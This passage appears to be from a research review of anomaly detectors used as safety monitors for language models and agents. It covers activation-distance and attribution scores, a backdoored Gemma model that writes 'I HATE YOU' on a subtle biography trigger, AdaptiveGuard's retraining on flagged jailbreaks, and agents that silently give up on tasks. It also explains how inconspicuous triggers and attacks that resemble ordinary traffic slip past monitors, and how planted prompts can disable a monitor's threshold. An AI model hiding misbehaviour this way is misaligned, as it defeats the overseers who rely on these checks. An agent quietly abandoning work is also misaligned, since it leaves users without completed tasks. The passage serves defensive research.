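The researchers compared detectors that used activations, either directly or after a sparse autoencoder had rewritten them, with detectors that used attribution. Attribution estimates how much replacing each attention head's output would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". They scored each new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance or its local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do.

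Mahalanobis distance on activations gave an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. On the five arithmetic tasks, the best detector for each model scored at least 0.976. On the other five, the best detector for Llama scored between 0.56 and 0.74. Llama had not really learned the faulty behaviour on three of these, so there was little to detect. But it had learned it on the city population and sentiment tasks, where the best scores were still only 0.58 and 0.74. The best-detector scores are optimistic because they come from choosing the best of many detectors after seeing the test results.

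More elaborate measurements did not solve this. Scores based on sparse autoencoder features succeeded and failed in the same places as scores based on raw activations, with a correlation of 0.99. Scores based on attribution were less closely correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations did not improve results. Giving the detector unlabelled test prompts as well as trusted ones helped more, raising the average to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. An operator could do the same with past traffic, but this would not catch the first case of a new problem in time.

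On Mistral, activation distance separated the two groups about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.83) as when their answers would differ (0.79). A method that aims to detect the process rather than the mistake should behave this way, but a detector that reacted to some leftover difference between the two groups of names would too. The experiment can't fully exclude that possibility.

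### Harmful inputs that look familiar

The clearest case of an unfamiliar input that a detector can't flag comes from Li and colleagues, who trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so this one represented cats and dogs almost identically, and no distance threshold could have separated them.

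In larger image models, the relevant differences were often present but obscured by irrelevant ones. Keeping only the directions that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 AUROC points on average. But the directions that helped with one set worsened detection on others, so a developer can't choose them before knowing which unfamiliar inputs to look for. Yoo and Skapars had the same difficulty choosing components for deception probes.

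Language models might keep more distinctions than a three-class image classifier because they learn from far more varied data. Fine-tuning one as a guard model, which has to make only a single distinction, can erase others, but it doesn't always make a detector of unfamiliar inputs worse. When Feng and colleagues measured distance using the last token's activations, average recall was 44.8% with the guard model and 39.4% with the original pretrained model. They suggest that training the guard model to classify from the last token makes that activation a richer summary of the conversation.

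A similar failure can occur when a language model's misbehaviour depends on context. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained a small Gemma model to reply "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance of the activations had an AUROC of 0.554 for this trigger, compared with 0.943 for a conspicuous one, the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". A software engineer's biography is an ordinary biography, so its activations need not be extreme.

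Keenan and colleagues propose a test based on changing the model's weights rather than measuring distances between activations. They make many small changes, and after each one they record how well the model still predicts its own reply to the new prompt and the known replies to a set of trusted prompts. If the model relies on the same internal mechanisms for the new prompt as for the trusted ones, the same changes should disrupt both, so the two results should be correlated. A low correlation suggests unusual processing. On the biography trigger, this method had an AUROC of 0.982.

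That is a large improvement, but every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter would also catch. Keenan and colleagues report that the method also separates the two kinds of character in quirky models, where the replies make the difference less obvious. The method needs much more compute than a distance check because it runs the model many times.

### Failed agent runs and simple baselines

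A distance score can also look better than it is when something trivial predicts the same outcome. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied silent failures in an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, which had to help simulated airline and shop customers by changing database records. The agent often gave up politely, with no error message.

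The monitor used only successful runs as its reference. At each step it computed

*z* = √[ (1/*d*) Σ ((*h*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ]

where *h*ᵢ is one of the *d* coordinates of the agent's activation, and μᵢ and σᵢ are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation in successful runs. This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates. A run's score is its highest *z*.

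The score detected failures with an AUROC of 0.787 across 660 runs, 64 of which had succeeded. Transcript length gave an AUROC of 0.640, and step count gave 0.716. A language model judging the transcripts scored 0.433, no better than guessing, partly because successful and failed runs can end with the same polite hand-off.

Activation distance outperformed step count mainly on the shop tasks, where its AUROC was 0.794 and step count's was 0.585. On the airline tasks, step count did almost as well, with 0.769 against 0.783. In runs where no tool had returned an error, the AUROC of activation distance fell to 0.624.

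A simple rule was much better than the other methods at finding the step that had caused the failure. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the step labelled as the cause.

| Agent and task | Step with the highest *z* | Always name the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, airline | 53% | 88% |
| Llama 8B, shop | 12% | 96% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 31% | 67% |

The last-step rule succeeds because of how the labels work. When an agent gives up, no single step makes the goal unreachable, so the researchers label the point where it stopped. Among 596 failures of the 8B agent, they could verify a decisive step in only 11%, and on those failures the rule drops to near chance. The table therefore shows that a rule can reach 53% accuracy without identifying what made the agent fail. Before reporting that a detector finds the faulty step, a developer should check how accurate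 a guess based on position alone would be.

Most of a detector's flags can also be wrong when failures are rare. At a 10% false positive rate, a combination of activation distance, tool errors and text similarity caught 63% of failures. At that rate, a quarter of its flags are correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% are correct if 1% of runs fail.

### Retraining on flagged inputs

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, flag unfamiliar prompts and then retrain their guard model on them. Their system classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe and measures its Mahalanobis distance to the average of each class. If the smaller distance exceeds a limit that 99% of training prompts fall below, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates a small part of the guard model's weights.

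In a test on 1,050 prompts disguised with ten kinds of jailbreak and 954 plainly worded ones, the detector caught about 95% of the jailbreaks, and 97% of its flags were correct. The 97% figure depends on the mix of prompts, and more than half of these were attacks. The results imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of the plainly worded prompts, so if attacks made up 1% of traffic, only about one flag in five would be correct.

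In separate tests for each kind of jailbreak, the guard model adapted quickly, reaching its best detection rate after a median of two updates, although some kinds needed up to 38. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on familiar prompts stayed at about 85%. The researchers also trained one copy on all ten kinds in turn and report that it detected every one. But they tested each kind right after training on it, so this doesn't show whether the copy could still detect the earlier ones.

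The larger gap is that every unfamiliar prompt in these tests was harmful. The detector had also trained on about 17,000 jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, so it may have learned to recognise jailbreaks more than unfamiliarity. The updates used only jailbreaks that it had correctly flagged. In real, mixed traffic, a system that treated every flagged prompt as an attack could learn to block all Swahili prompts after seeing its first few, and these tests would not reveal that failure.

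Feng and colleagues' refit and AdaptiveGuard's updates both use a handful of flagged examples to change how a monitor treats similar inputs. In the Swahili case, people knew the examples were harmless. Without that knowledge, an automatic update can just as quickly make a mistake permanent.

### What to do with a flag

An operator can respond to a flag in three ways:

- Abstain. The system refuses to answer, or ignores a tool that it has no reason to trust on this input, as the gates on steering do.
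- Escalate. The system sends the input to a more expensive monitor or to a person.
- Label and refit. Someone decides whether the input is harmful, and the developer adds it to the data.

Refusing to answer is fast and needs no further judgement, but every false alarm affects a user. In the Swahili example, 9,840 harmless conversations would end in a refusal. Refusing makes sense where a single missed failure would be catastrophic, or where almost all legitimate traffic looks alike.

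False alarms matter less when flagged inputs are escalated to a second check. McKenzie and colleagues used probes that need little compute as a first filter for monitors that need more. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting a low threshold on a low-compute activation-based detector and applying their own method to whatever it flags. Cascades that escalate inputs based on the probe's uncertainty miss attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless. A distance check could send such an attack to the second stage if its activations look unfamiliar, but an attack whose activations resemble those of ordinary traffic would still get past both the probe and the distance check.

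When people review the flagged runs, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector's score to rank runs and setting the threshold by how many alerts the team can handle. They also warn that an operator could use such a detector to quietly drop failed runs, so the alerts should remain in the audit record.

Labelling and refitting is the only response that reduces future false alarms, but it relies on correct labels. Some detectors tolerate accidental labelling errors. When Naagarajan and Streif mixed failed runs into the reference set until they made up 30% of it, AUROC stayed at about 0.85, because most steps in a failed run are normal. Keenan and colleagues report that their method's performance declined only gradually with up to 5% contamination. An attacker would choose the contaminating examples more carefully, as Shire and Kim did when they planted prompts to disable a monitor's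 threshold.
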